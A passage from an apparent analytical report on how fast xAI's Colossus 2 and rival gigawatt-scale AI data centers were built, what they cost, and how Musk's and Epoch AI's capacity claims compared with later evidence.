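| Epoch AI, construction only | about $12 million | Land, buildings and utility works at standard rates |
| Epoch AI, whole site | $37.8 million | Construction, GPUs, servers and network |

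Epoch estimates a cost of about $38 million per megawatt at every stage of the site, from 239 MW to the 1,531 MW it projects for 2027. Applying the same standard costs each time would produce this consistency, so it isn't evidence that the figure is right. If xAI built as cheaply as the draft says, the site cost closer to $27 billion at 946 MW, and Epoch's total is about $9 billion too high.

The draft's figure of $2.7 million per megawatt probably leaves out some of what the site needed. At that rate, the first two clusters, with 430 MW of compute power, would have cost about $1.2 billion to build. SpaceX reports that xAI bought $809 million of goods and services from Tesla between January 2025 and April 2026. If most of that was for Megapacks, the batteries would account for much of the construction budget, even after subtracting the ones at Colossus 1. xAI also rented most of its turbines,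 so their cost would appear as rent over several years rather than as construction.

At Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX would need about 15 months to recover Epoch's figure of $18.6 billion for the two clusters, chips included, before electricity and other running costs. Morningstar concluded that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month because it used the $2.7 million per megawatt, which excludes the chips.

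Even if xAI saved as much on construction as the draft claims, it still had to buy the hardware, which makes up about two-thirds of Epoch's total and about nine-tenths of the lower total. A cheap, fast retrofit therefore saves a lab much time but only a modest share of the money. A lab that copied xAI's building methods would still need around $26 million per megawatt for equipment and a place in Nvidia's queue.

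## The January 2026 switch-on and the road to a gigawatt

On Saturday 17 January 2026, Musk wrote on X that Colossus 2 was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and said that upgrades would bring it to 1.5 GW in April. Contractors had begun clearing land at the site 323 days earlier. To reach a gigawatt in those 323 days, xAI would have had to add about 3.1 MW a day, almost three times the rate at which it built the first cluster there.

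Epoch AI replied on X two days later. It agreed that Colossus 2 was running, but expected the site to reach 1 GW only in May, because the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 Blackwell GPUs at full power "even in winter conditions", when cold air makes cooling easier. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, which reproduces both posts, puts the cooling capacity at 350 MW. At about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, that would be enough for roughly 160,000 GPUs, or 29 percent of the 550,000.

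Epoch AI's later timeline gives only 239 MW of IT power for 13 January, four days before Musk's post. That is the power the installed computers needed, whereas the January estimate of 350 MW is the load the cooling equipment could handle. Epoch's image from 13 January shows a new array of dry coolers (large fans that blow outside air over pipes of hot fluid) that looks almost complete. Epoch first describes the array as operational in April. If the 350 MW estimate included it, that would explain much of the gap.

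The strongest evidence against Musk's claim is the June 2026 filing by his company SpaceX. In it, SpaceX described two clusters at Colossus 2, with 210 and 220 MW of compute power, and called a further 400 MW the next phase of expansion. Even if the second cluster was already running on 17 January, the site had 430 MW of compute power, which is about 490 MW of IT power, or 590 to 690 MW with cooling at Epoch's usual overheads.

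It is also unclear what happened on 17 January. Epoch dates the first 110,000 GPUs to October, and Musk didn't say what had changed since then. xAI may have spent the three months getting the cluster ready for large training jobs, which would fit SemiAnalysis's September forecast.

### What the gigawatt could have referred to

Companies count megawatts in several ways, so the claim deserves a test against each of them:

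| What "a gigawatt" might have counted | Estimate for January 2026 |
|---|---|
| IT power at Colossus 2 | 239 MW |
| Facility power at Colossus 2 | 290–330 MW |
| Facility power at Colossus 1 and 2 together | 690–810 MW |
| Turbines running for Colossus 2 | about 600 MW, at most about 950 MW |
| Compute power of the 550,000 planned GPUs | about 1,090 MW |

The estimate for both sites adds Epoch AI's figure of 340 MW of IT power for Colossus 1. The total is still well short of a gigawatt, and Musk's post was only about Colossus 2. SpaceX reported in its June filing, five months after the post, that the two sites together had about 1.0 GW of compute power.

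The turbine estimate is less certain. Cleanview counted about 59 turbines in mid-May, with a total capacity of roughly 1.3 GW, or an average of 22 MW each. At that average, the 27 turbines xAI reported in January could produce about 600 MW. Even if all 27 had been as large as the first seven, at 35 MW each, they would have reached 945 MW. The plant therefore probably passed a gigawatt between January and May.

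Only the plan comes to a gigawatt. SpaceX gives 210 MW for the first 110,000 GPUs and 220 MW for each 110,000 of the newer GB300s, so the 550,000 GPUs that Musk had announced in July 2025 would need:

210 MW + 4 × 220 MW = 1,090 MW

Others were already using the term this way. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis titled an article *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, although the site then had cooling for only about 200 MW. Introl's *xAI Colossus Hits 2 GW*, a vendor's blog post about an announcement Musk made on 30 December, listed Colossus 2 as operational with 550,000 GPUs and about 1 GW.

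Musk was therefore most likely describing the finished design. But he wrote that the cluster was operational and would be upgraded to 1.5 GW within three months, which most readers would take to mean that a gigawatt was already running. In that sense the claim was false, because about a quarter of a gigawatt was running.

Epoch had also been too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), published in November, projected that Colossus 2 would reach a gigawatt of facility power in February 2026, 12 months after construction began. Epoch noted that the 12-month timeline was xAI's own projection. It also expected computing capacity of 1.4 million H100-equivalents, five times that of the first cluster, which assumed that xAI would install all 550,000 GPUs. By January the images showed too little cooling for that, and Epoch moved its projected gigawatt date to May.

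### From 239 to 946 megawatts

Epoch's timeline for the following months has two large steps:

| Date of image | Days since land clearing | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 2025 | 233 | 239 MW | 290–330 MW | 278,000 |
| 13 January 2026 | 319 | 239 MW | 290–330 MW | 278,000 |
| 6 April 2026 | 402 | 490 MW | 590–690 MW | 556,000 |
| 15 June 2026 | 472 | 946 MW | 1,140–1,320 MW | 1,112,000 |

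The site grew by 707 MW in the 239 days from October to June, or about 3 MW a day. That is roughly two and a half to three times as fast as the first cluster, which grew by 1.0 to 1.2 MW a day. xAI no longer had to find a site or set up a power plant from scratch, and by then it was also fitting out a second building. The real growth was probably smoother than the table shows, because Epoch adds a cluster's whole capacity on the date of the first image in which the cluster looks complete.

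The June figure of 946 MW of IT power is an estimate. Epoch AI combined the "over 400" MW that SpaceX planned to add with the first two clusters to get about 830 MW of compute power, then multiplied by 1.14. It checked the result against the equipment outside and found that the cooling could support about 850 MW and the turbines about 900 MW. Both are below 946 MW but well within the margin of error.

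These checks show that the site had power and cooling for the new GPUs, but satellite images cannot show whether the GPUs were inside. On 1 June, two weeks before the image, SpaceX still described them as the next phase. The 946 MW figure is therefore best read as the capacity that was ready, which xAI may have filled somewhat later.

SpaceX's next quarterly report suggests that it did so quickly. According to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, the report gave the company's total capacity as 1.4 GW. Musk discussed the results on a call in early August. If SpaceX counts server power alone, Colossus 1 accounts for about 300 MW of that. This leaves 1.1 GW for Colossus 2, almost exactly what 550,000 GPUs would need. The report may have used another measure or included other sites, but the match suggests that xAI had all the GPUs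 of the original plan running by about August.

Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt of facility power, the measure Epoch uses, between 6 April and 15 June, 402 to 472 days after land clearing. If capacity grew evenly between the images from those two dates, the site crossed the threshold between about 10 and 29 May, depending on the overhead for cooling. That estimate matches Epoch's January forecast of May, while its November forecast was about three months too early.

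By SpaceX's stricter measure, compute power, the site needed almost all of its 550,000 GPUs to reach a gigawatt. Judging by the quarterly report, it got there in about August, more than six months after Musk's post.

### What xAI did in 64 days

According to SpaceX's filing, xAI brought the second cluster online in 64 days. The cluster has 110,000 GB300 processors and 220 MW of compute power, and Epoch matches it to the 6 April image.

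According to Epoch, the first cluster was ready by 19 October and the second came online between 13 January and 6 April, 86 to 169 days later. That is longer than xAI's count, which, like the 92 days it gives for doubling Colossus 1, leaves out part of the time between one working cluster and the next.

The 64 days most likely measure the work done after the building and power are ready, mainly installing racks, connecting them and starting them up. SpaceX separates the two kinds of work. It says in its filing that available power and the "powered shell", a building with electricity, together determine how quickly it can add computing. The timing of the cooling work also suggests that the 64 days leave out earlier construction. If the cluster was ready on 6 April, the count began on 1 February, when the new array of dry coolers had looked almost complete for more than two weeks. If the cluster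 was ready earlier, the count also began earlier, but no earlier than mid-November, when xAI may already have started on the array.

The figure is credible as a measure of that last stage. The cluster needed about 1,530 racks, so crews would have had to install 24 a day. At Colossus 1, xAI installed about 1,560 racks in the 52 to 82 days between the first rack and Musk's announcement, or 19 to 30 a day. The pace at Colossus 2 falls within that range, although its racks were denser.

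SpaceX's figures of 122, 91 and 64 days don't establish a steady improvement, because the first count starts at groundbreaking and the last probably starts once a hall has power. If the 91-day and 64-day counts start at the same point, the drop between them may be a real gain of about 30 percent, which would be reasonable for a team installing almost the same racks a second time. But xAI's speed at installing racks has hardly changed since the equivalent stage in 2024. The site grew faster because xAI prepared more space, power and cooling at once.

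### Was Colossus 2 first?

SpaceX says in its prospectus that it was the first to build a coherent gigawatt-scale training cluster. This claim is narrower than Musk's in January and easier to defend, because "gigawatt-scale" can refer to a design and "coherent" rules out larger sites whose GPUs do not form one network. Colossus 2 had also reached, or was about to reach, a gigawatt of facility power when SpaceX published the filing.

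The main rival is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to reach a gigawatt of facility power in January 2026, a month before Colossus 2. New Carlisle took the lead on 23 June 2025 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's record of the largest AI data centers by computing capacity. Colossus 2 had 278,000 in January 2026, so by that measure it was neither the largest AI data center nor the first of its size when Musk announced it as the first gigawatt cluster. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled over the next five months.

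The claim about a coherent cluster could still be true despite New Carlisle's size, since a large data center may split its chips between many separate jobs. By June, though, xAI was also sharing Colossus 2 with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software. SpaceX may well have been first to connect that many GPUs in one network, but the main evidence is still its own account.

### From one warehouse to five sites

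Musk announced on 30 December 2025 that xAI had bought another building near Colossus 2. He called it MACROHARDRR, after Macrohard, the name of the original warehouse. Introl described it as the third building, counting Colossus 1, and said it would bring the total to nearly 2 GW. Introl claimed in its headline that Colossus had already reached that size, but even in June 2026, Epoch's estimates for Colossus 1 and 2 added up to only about 1.3 GW of IT power.

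xAI has since added three more sites. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026), a report based on the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, gives the number of GPUs planned for each:

| Site | What it was before | GPUs planned |
|---|---|---|
| Macrohard, Memphis | Warehouse | 330,000 |
| MACROHARDRR, Southaven | Existing building | 220,000 |
| Minihard, near the state line | Land for a new building | 220,000 |
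| Gun Range, Southaven | Training center for police and firefighters | about 420,000 with Spam |
| Spam, Southaven | Warehouse that stored the canned meat | about 420,000 with Gun Range |

Macrohard and MACROHARDRR together hold 550,000 GPUs, the number Musk had originally announced for Colossus 2. He plans to use Gun Range for training and Spam for inference (running finished models for users). At Gun Range, xAI is putting up two single-story buildings on about 23 hectares. Spam is another retrofit, on about 21 hectares.

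Unlike with its earlier builds, xAI had no existing shell to use for Minihard and Gun Range. In March 2026 it applied to put up another building next to its Southaven site for $659 million, and in July it confirmed that it was building Minihard, which is probably the same project. Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that Minihard took only about five months to build and that Gun Range should take about four. SemiAnalysis considers SpaceX possibly the fastest data center builder in the world.

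Five months is about a quarter of the usual time to build a shell. Some outside evidence supports the five-month figure. Epoch listed no third building at Colossus 2 in its 6 April entry, but on 15 June it saw one with half its roof. Epoch expected that building to be complete in late February 2027. If it is Minihard, xAI finished construction almost four months earlier than Epoch projected. xAI's early projects were retrofits, which showed little about how fast it could build from bare ground. Minihard is the first good sign that it can do this quickly too. But finishing the building doesn't mean the cluster is working, and *Elon Is Doing It Again* doesn't give the number of GPUs running inside.

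Part of the speed came from starting work before permit coverage was in place. In October 2026, SpaceX disclosed a notice that its subsidiary MZX Tech had received from MDEQ, the Mississippi environmental regulator. MDEQ found that earthworks and construction had begun before the state's stormwater permit for large building projects covered them. It sought up to $25,000 for each day of violation, or about $6.1 million across three sites. At the full daily rate, that is 244 days, or almost three months per site on average. SpaceX said it was cooperating. The total is less than 1 percent of the cost of the $659 million building, so it gives a company in a hurry little reason to wait for permit coverage.

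### The schedule for the end of 2026

In late September, Musk said that 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s were already running, according to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU！马斯克要把Colossus 2建成全球最大AI数据中心* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. He said another 220,000 GB300s would come online that weekend, 220,000 more at the end of November and a final 220,000 by the end of December. He also said that bringing large amounts of computing online quickly was extremely hard.

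The three batches roughly match the three new sites. Minihard was due to hold 220,000 GPUs, and Musk later said Gun Range would start up by the end of November and Spam in December. With all three, Colossus 2 would have 1.21 million GPUs, more than twice as many as in September.

Outside estimates were slow to catch up. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still put Colossus 2 at 946 MW on 6 November, behind New Carlisle at 1,037 MW. The difference is well within Epoch's margin of error, so either site could have been larger. Epoch's August page on Colossus 2 relied on a 23 June image, so its estimate may have missed GPUs that xAI added over the summer.

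A 6 December news brief from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, gives a newer figure of 1,246 MW for Colossus 2's IT power, which makes it the largest AI data center in the world. The brief cites no source, but its figures for New Carlisle and OpenAI's Abilene site are identical to Epoch's, so this one is probably Epoch's too. With the usual allowance for network and storage, 550,000 GPUs would need 1,243 MW, so the new estimate matches the number of GPUs that Musk said were running in September, before any of the three batches.

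| Musk's target | Due | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | Said to be running on 17 January 2026 | Facility power passed 1 GW in about May |
| 1.5 GW | April 2026 | Facility power reached about 1.5 GW between August and late September |
| 770,000 GPUs | Late September 2026 | Not visible in the December estimate |
| 990,000 GPUs | End of November 2026 | Not visible in the December estimate |
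| 1.21 million GPUs | End of December 2026 | Not yet due |

The two missing batches may be partly in place. Estimates like Epoch's lag behind events by weeks or months, and no one has shown that the Minihard GPUs are not running. But neither SpaceX nor an outside observer had confirmed them ten weeks after Musk said they would start up that weekend.

Musk's latest forecast suggests that much of the work is still ahead. According to the brief, he wrote in a post that the IT power of Colossus 2 would double in about 30 days. Doubling 1,246 MW would give about 2.5 GW, enough for 1.1 million GPUs. If he was starting from 1,246 MW, nearly all of the growth he promised in September would have to come in December and early January. xAI would have to add more than 40 MW a day, compared with an average of 3 MW a day between October 2025 and June 2026. It could do that only if most of the racks were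 already in the buildings and needed only power or cooling.

Power could well be the problem. Running and cooling 2.5 GW of IT equipment takes 3.0 to 3.5 GW of electricity. The temporary turbines counted in July and Musk's unconfirmed gigawatt from the grid would together supply about 2.8 GW. xAI would have to cover the rest with its delayed permanent turbines. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that the company is also installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours of batteries, but these cannot make up for a lasting shortage.

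SpaceX has set much larger targets for 2027. On the August earnings call, Musk said the company would end 2026 with more than 2 GW of capacity and should end 2027 closer to 10 GW than to 5. By November, the estimate for 2027 had risen to about 13 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues think this is possible. They have identified sites for more than 9 GW, including some at SpaceX's rocket base in Texas, and count 3.6 GW under construction.

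They also write that Colossus 2 adds nearly 2 GW in just under a year. That figure must include buildings that had not yet started up, because the December estimate of IT power is only about 1 GW higher than the one for the previous January. Building 13 GW in the year and a half they use would mean adding about 24 MW a day, eight times the pace at Colossus 2 between October and June. By their count, SpaceX has found just over 8 GW of power for more than 9 GW of data centers. They add that xAI now often looks for power while a site is being built.

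## How long other companies' largest sites took

Four other AI sites are big enough to compare with Colossus 2: OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas, the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic, Meta's Prometheus in Ohio and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia. In November 2025, Epoch AI found that the large American sites it tracked had taken, or would take, between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. Colossus 2 was the fastest, at a projected 12 months. The projected dates have since passed, so they can be compared with what happened.

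Epoch AI times every site using the same three events. The first is the start of visible land clearing or construction. The second is first operation, marked by either the earliest sign of a live electrical load or a finished building with its power and cooling in place. The third is when the whole campus passes a gigawatt of facility power.

| Site | Start | First operation | IT power at that point | One gigawatt of facility power |
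|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 28 Feb 2025 | by 19 Oct 2025 (192–233 days) | 239 MW | May 2026 (436–455 days) |
| Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 Sept 2025 (483 days) | 103 MW | about 1 Nov 2026 (884 days) |
| New Carlisle | 9 Feb 2024 | 23 June 2025 (500 days) | 398 MW | 23 March 2026 (773 days) |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 Oct 2025 (919 days) | 321 MW | Not reached |
| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 14 Oct 2025 (1,279 days) | 76 MW | Not reached |

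The gigawatt dates add Epoch's usual overheads to its IT power, with the higher one for Abilene.

### Abilene: eight new buildings and a gas plant

Abilene was the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. The developer Crusoe constructs the buildings, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. All eight buildings are new, and each has 103 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to 31 May 2024 and the first building's start of operation to 26 September 2025, almost 16 months later.

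Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* gives a shorter time for the first two buildings, 12 months, which it calls the fastest Cleanview has measured. It counts from September 2024, when Crusoe began vertical construction, so it excludes the groundwork. Thousands of people worked on the site around the clock. Crusoe announced on 30 September 2025 that the first phase was live, but a satellite image taken four days earlier shows trucks and construction equipment still around the second building. Epoch dates that building to 24 December.

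The site gets its power from the grid and its own gas plant. A 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024, was enough for the first two buildings. Crusoe also applied to build a 360 MW gas plant, and Texas approved the permit in six days. Together they could supply 560 MW, close to the 577 MW that four buildings need with cooling. The next buildings probably depended on a 1 GW substation, which looked complete in late July 2026. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings.

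Crusoe did not keep up its early pace. It started the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. Epoch estimates that they began operating on 23 May 2026, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that they were not yet online. Cleanview also cites reporting by The Information that power and cooling faults took the site offline for days at a time in its first winter. The gas plants were also expensive. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the plants, compared with $9 billion to $11 billion for a typical building with power but no chips.

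Epoch's database now lists Abilene at 824 MW. The last 206 MW is an estimate based on how long earlier buildings took, because Oracle gave no date for the final two.

### New Carlisle: many ordinary buildings on grid power

Amazon built New Carlisle on Indiana farmland from copies of one fairly small building, each about 57 MW. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, land clearing began on 9 February 2024 and seven buildings were running by 23 June 2025. Amazon opened almost four times as much capacity as Crusoe in about the same time after clearing land.

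The design of Amazon's site left less to install. The buildings cool their computers directly with air and have no chillers outside. Amazon designs the site's Trainium2 chips itself, so it did not need an allocation from Nvidia. The electricity comes from the grid, with generators as backup.

DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports a far shorter build, in which construction started in September 2024 and seven buildings were running within seven months. Contractors had already been clearing land for about seven months when construction started, so Amazon's build time, like xAI's, depends on which event counts as the start. The seven buildings may well have started up before June, because Epoch's June date relies on its default allowance of 150 days after the roof is finished.

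Five more buildings brought the site to 910 MW of IT power on 23 March 2026, or about 1,090 MW with cooling. Cleanview's satellite analysis also found that the site passed a gigawatt that month. New Carlisle reached a gigawatt about two months before Colossus 2, although it took almost 11 months longer from land clearing. Cleanview concludes that grid power, "not jet engines", delivered the first gigawatt data center. So a grid connection need not delay a site if the builder arranges it early enough, but Amazon started a year before xAI.

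New Carlisle has had 1,037 MW since October 2026, more than any site except Colossus 2. Its computing capacity is 818,000 H100-equivalents, less than Abilene's 1,019,000, because its chips do less work per watt. Epoch expects the next 14 buildings in March 2028.

### Prometheus: fast tents, slow power

Meta began the Prometheus site as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched it to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* starts its timeline in April 2022, when contractors cleared land for the first two buildings it includes. The 1,279 days from then to first operation include almost three years before the switch, so they are a poor measure of how fast Meta can build for AI.

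Meta's tents are a better test. Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy* describes them as aluminum structures covered in weatherproof fabric. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that they use prefabricated power and cooling modules and have no backup diesel generators. Meta therefore accepts a greater risk of outages to build faster. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* reports that tents halved the time to build computing capacity at the site, where the first five buildings had taken two to three years each.

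Contractors were clearing land at the northern end of the site on 1 June 2025, and one of the tents there had its roof by 14 October, 135 days later. An ordinary shell takes 18 to 24 months. Epoch saw roofs on five tents there in January 2026. Cleanview, citing city permits, says work on five tents started between April and June 2026, which cannot be right for the first tents. April to June 2025 would fit.

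But the tents had to wait for electricity. Meta signed a ten-year deal with the pipeline company Williams for two 200 MW gas plants separate from the grid. Infrared drone footage from 31 August 2026 showed the southern plant running at about 69 percent of its capacity and heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six tents beside it. The northern tents looked finished, but their plant was not running yet.

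Epoch expected the first northern tents to start up by 30 November. If they did, they took 547 days from land clearing, two months longer than the first permanent building at Abilene. Using tents simplified the shell for Meta, as buying a warehouse did for xAI. But xAI then brought in temporary turbines, while Meta waited for a permanent power plant.

Epoch's database lists Prometheus at 676 MW, including 205 MW that depends on that November estimate. With cooling, the site would need about 810 MW. Epoch projects that it will pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2027.

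### Fairwater Atlanta: part of a larger campus

Microsoft rents Fairwater Atlanta from QTS, a data center developer. QTS announced the project in August 2022 and planned up to 7 million square feet of data centers on 615 acres of rural land, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025). Microsoft's part is much smaller, at 85 acres and more than a million square feet (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

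Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site has new buildings, built in pairs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* dates land clearing to 9 April 2023 and the first pair's start of operation to 14 October 2025. Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft unveils Atlanta datacenter as part of AI superfactory network* confirms that the site began operating that month. The first pair took two and a half years, longer than at Abilene or New Carlisle, but it alone had 321 MW, more than the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch records no power plant at the site, so it presumably runs on grid power.

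A second pair followed on 14 June 2026 and brought the site to 636 MW, Epoch's latest figure. That is about 760 to 890 MW with cooling. QTS is building two more shells, but Microsoft may not be their tenant.

Having a gigawatt in one place matters less to Microsoft than to xAI, because Microsoft links its Fairwater sites over long distances. The other Fairwater site, in Wisconsin, took even longer to start. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* shows 1,007 days between land clearing and the first building, which has 369 MW. Microsoft plans to have about 2,260 MW there in 2028, the most at any site Epoch AI tracks.

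### How the 2025 projections turned out

All five sites missed the month in which Epoch had expected them to reach a gigawatt:

| Site | Projected in November 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached, now expected in 2027 |
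| Abilene | July 2026 | About 1 November 2026 |

Three sites were two to four months late. After Oracle posted in April that only 200 MW was operating at Abilene, Epoch AI moved its forecast for the last two buildings there from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

The other two misses are partly due to changes in what Epoch counted or estimated. In April, Epoch removed five ordinary data centers and one tent from its count for Prometheus, after an industry expert said that Meta had retrofitted other buildings for the cluster. At Fairwater Atlanta, all four of Microsoft's buildings are running, but they add up to less than a gigawatt.

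Epoch's forecast for Fairwater Wisconsin was more accurate. Epoch expected the first phase in March 2026, and Microsoft announced it on 16 April. The expected completion of the whole site has moved from September 2027 to May 2028, but Microsoft has also redesigned the site and added buildings.

Epoch AI (2025) summarized its findings in the headline "Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less". Of these five sites, only Colossus 2 has taken less than two years, at 14 to 15 months. New Carlisle took six weeks longer than two years. Prometheus has already passed the upper limit of 3.6 years if counted from 2022. The 12 months given for xAI was too optimistic, but its site was still the fastest by a wide margin.

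### Six months against 15

The best-known comparison in xAI's favor comes from SemiAnalysis, which compares six months at Colossus 2 with 15 months for Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. The six months end when the cooling was installed, not when the chips were running. SemiAnalysis does not say which events mark the 15 months, but its chart tracks when data centers are ready, not when GPUs start running.

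It was therefore probably comparing cooling in both cases. Abilene's first building had its chillers by 28 June 2025, 13 months after land clearing. By 26 September, crews had moved on to the third building's chillers, so about 200 MW of cooling after 15 or 16 months is plausible.

xAI's lead grows from nine months to between 11 and 12.5 months if running chips are measured at both sites. Abilene had 206 MW of IT power running after 572 days, or almost 19 months. Colossus 2 had 239 MW running after 192 to 233 days, or between six and eight months.

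The real weakness of the comparison is that it sets a retrofit against new construction. Crusoe began with empty land, while xAI bought a building with a roof. The closest equivalent at a new site is the day a building gets its own roof, and Epoch's image logs give approximate dates for several:

| Building | Roof in place | Running | Days between | IT power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 7 March 2025 (purchase) | by 19 Oct 2025 | 185–226 | 239 MW |
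| New Carlisle, buildings 12–16 | by 26 Sept 2025 | 23 March 2026 | 178 | 284 MW |
| New Carlisle, buildings 8–11 | by 10 May 2025 | 23 Dec 2025 | 227 | 228 MW |
| Abilene, buildings 3–4 | by 26 Sept 2025 | 23 May 2026 | 239 | 206 MW |
| Prometheus, one northern tent | by 14 Oct 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 412 | about 26 MW |

From this point on, xAI was no faster than Amazon and only a little faster than Crusoe. The dates are rough because roofs may have been finished before the images that show them, and Epoch estimated most of the start dates from the progress of earlier buildings. But the errors would have to be large for xAI to still have a nine-month lead.

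Counting from when a building has a roof somewhat understates xAI's speed. By the time Amazon's later buildings had roofs, the site already had power and a trained workforce, and crews could have been preparing the outdoor equipment for months. xAI bought a bare warehouse with no cooling and almost no electricity, and it did not yet own the power plant it used. Counting from land clearing, however, exaggerates xAI's speed. Most of its roughly nine-to-ten-month lead over New Carlisle in starting the first computers still seems to come from having a building on the first day.

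xAI also kept its lead after the first computers were running. Colossus 2 then added about 3 MW a day until June 2026. New Carlisle added 1.9 MW a day from its first operation to its gigawatt, and Abilene 1.8. The shells help to explain this as well, because the second building at Colossus 2 was another retrofit, while Amazon and Crusoe had to keep constructing new ones.

### The two-year benchmark

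SpaceX's own comparison is weaker. SpaceX uses a benchmark of about two years for a 100 MW greenfield site and gives 91 days for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Taken at face value, these figures would make xAI about eight times as fast.

But SpaceX is comparing the last part of a retrofit with an entire new build. The benchmark includes building a shell, while the 91 days leave out much of xAI's work on the warehouse it bought. SpaceX does at least count until the computers were running, rather than until cooling was installed, if "online" has its usual meaning.

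Two years is also slow by the standards of xAI's closest competitors. The first building at Abilene is almost exactly the benchmark's size, and Crusoe had it running in 16 months. Amazon opened four times the benchmark's capacity in about the same time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. Microsoft's sites took more than two years, but their first phases were more than three times as big as the benchmark.

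Colossus 2 went from the first work on the ground to first operation 2.1 to 2.5 times as fast as Abilene, and its first cluster was more than twice as large. That advantage is substantial but far less than a factor of eight, and the existing warehouse accounts for a good part of it.

### How fast the largest site is growing

These sites have alternated as the largest AI data center. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. Its analysts fitted an exponential curve to the capacity of the largest site at each point in time.

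The rate is uncertain because there are only about ten records. When Epoch varied the sizes and dates at random within their likely errors, most of the results showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year, or a doubling every 5 to 10 months. Epoch found in September that the record for IT power grows more slowly, by 2.3 times a year, or a doubling every ten months. The rest of the growth in computing, about 40 percent a year, comes from chips that do more per watt.

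Epoch AI's June analysis ranked Prometheus as the largest site in February and again in May 2026, but its current estimates put Prometheus at 419,000 H100-equivalents on both dates, behind New Carlisle. The overall trend is still one doubling about every seven months. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 for the end of November 2026, which is 3.9 doublings in 27 months.

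xAI is therefore at the front of the trend but has not broken away from it. Its sites held the record from September 2024 until June 2025, when New Carlisle overtook Colossus 1. xAI then went about a year without the largest site, until Colossus 2 took the lead in June 2026.

In the same June analysis, Epoch forecast that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected Google's Goodnight site to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids to reach 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million in January 2028.

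The estimates behind that forecast have since changed in xAI's favor. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids to about 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Colossus 2 has also grown by a third since June, and in August Epoch projected that it would reach 1.8 million in early 2027. Goodnight would be only slightly larger than Colossus 2, and Cedar Rapids would be about a quarter larger, which is within the factor of 1.3 that Epoch allows for error.

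If Musk delivers the 1.21 million GPUs he has promised, Colossus 2 would have about 3 million H100-equivalents, more than either of those sites. Hyperion would then be the first site to clearly surpass it. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects that Hyperion will have 4.1 million H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028.

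## Who used the finished clusters

xAI built both clusters to train Grok, but by October 2026 other companies had contracts for about half of the computing capacity there. The largest customer was Anthropic, a direct competitor, which had taken over the whole of Colossus 1.

### From working GPUs to a new Grok

Grok 3 came out in February 2025, 168 days after Musk announced the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. xAI had doubled the cluster by then, so later work on Grok 3 may have used some of the new chips.

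Grok 4 followed in July 2025. xAI can't have trained it at Colossus 2, where the first GPUs had yet to start up.

In a May 2026 passage from its filing, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX said that Grok 5, the next major version, "is currently being trained at COLOSSUS II". Musk said on the August earnings call that Grok 5 should be out before the end of the year (SpaceX, 2026).

| Model | Cluster | Cluster ready | Release | Gap |
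|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Colossus 1, first 100,000 GPUs | 2 September 2024 | February 2025 | 168 days |
| Grok 4 | Colossus 1, 200,000 GPUs | 17 February 2025 | July 2025 | about 5 months |
| Grok 5 | Colossus 2, first 110,000 GPUs or later ones | by 19 October 2025 | expected by end of 2026 | at least 289 days |

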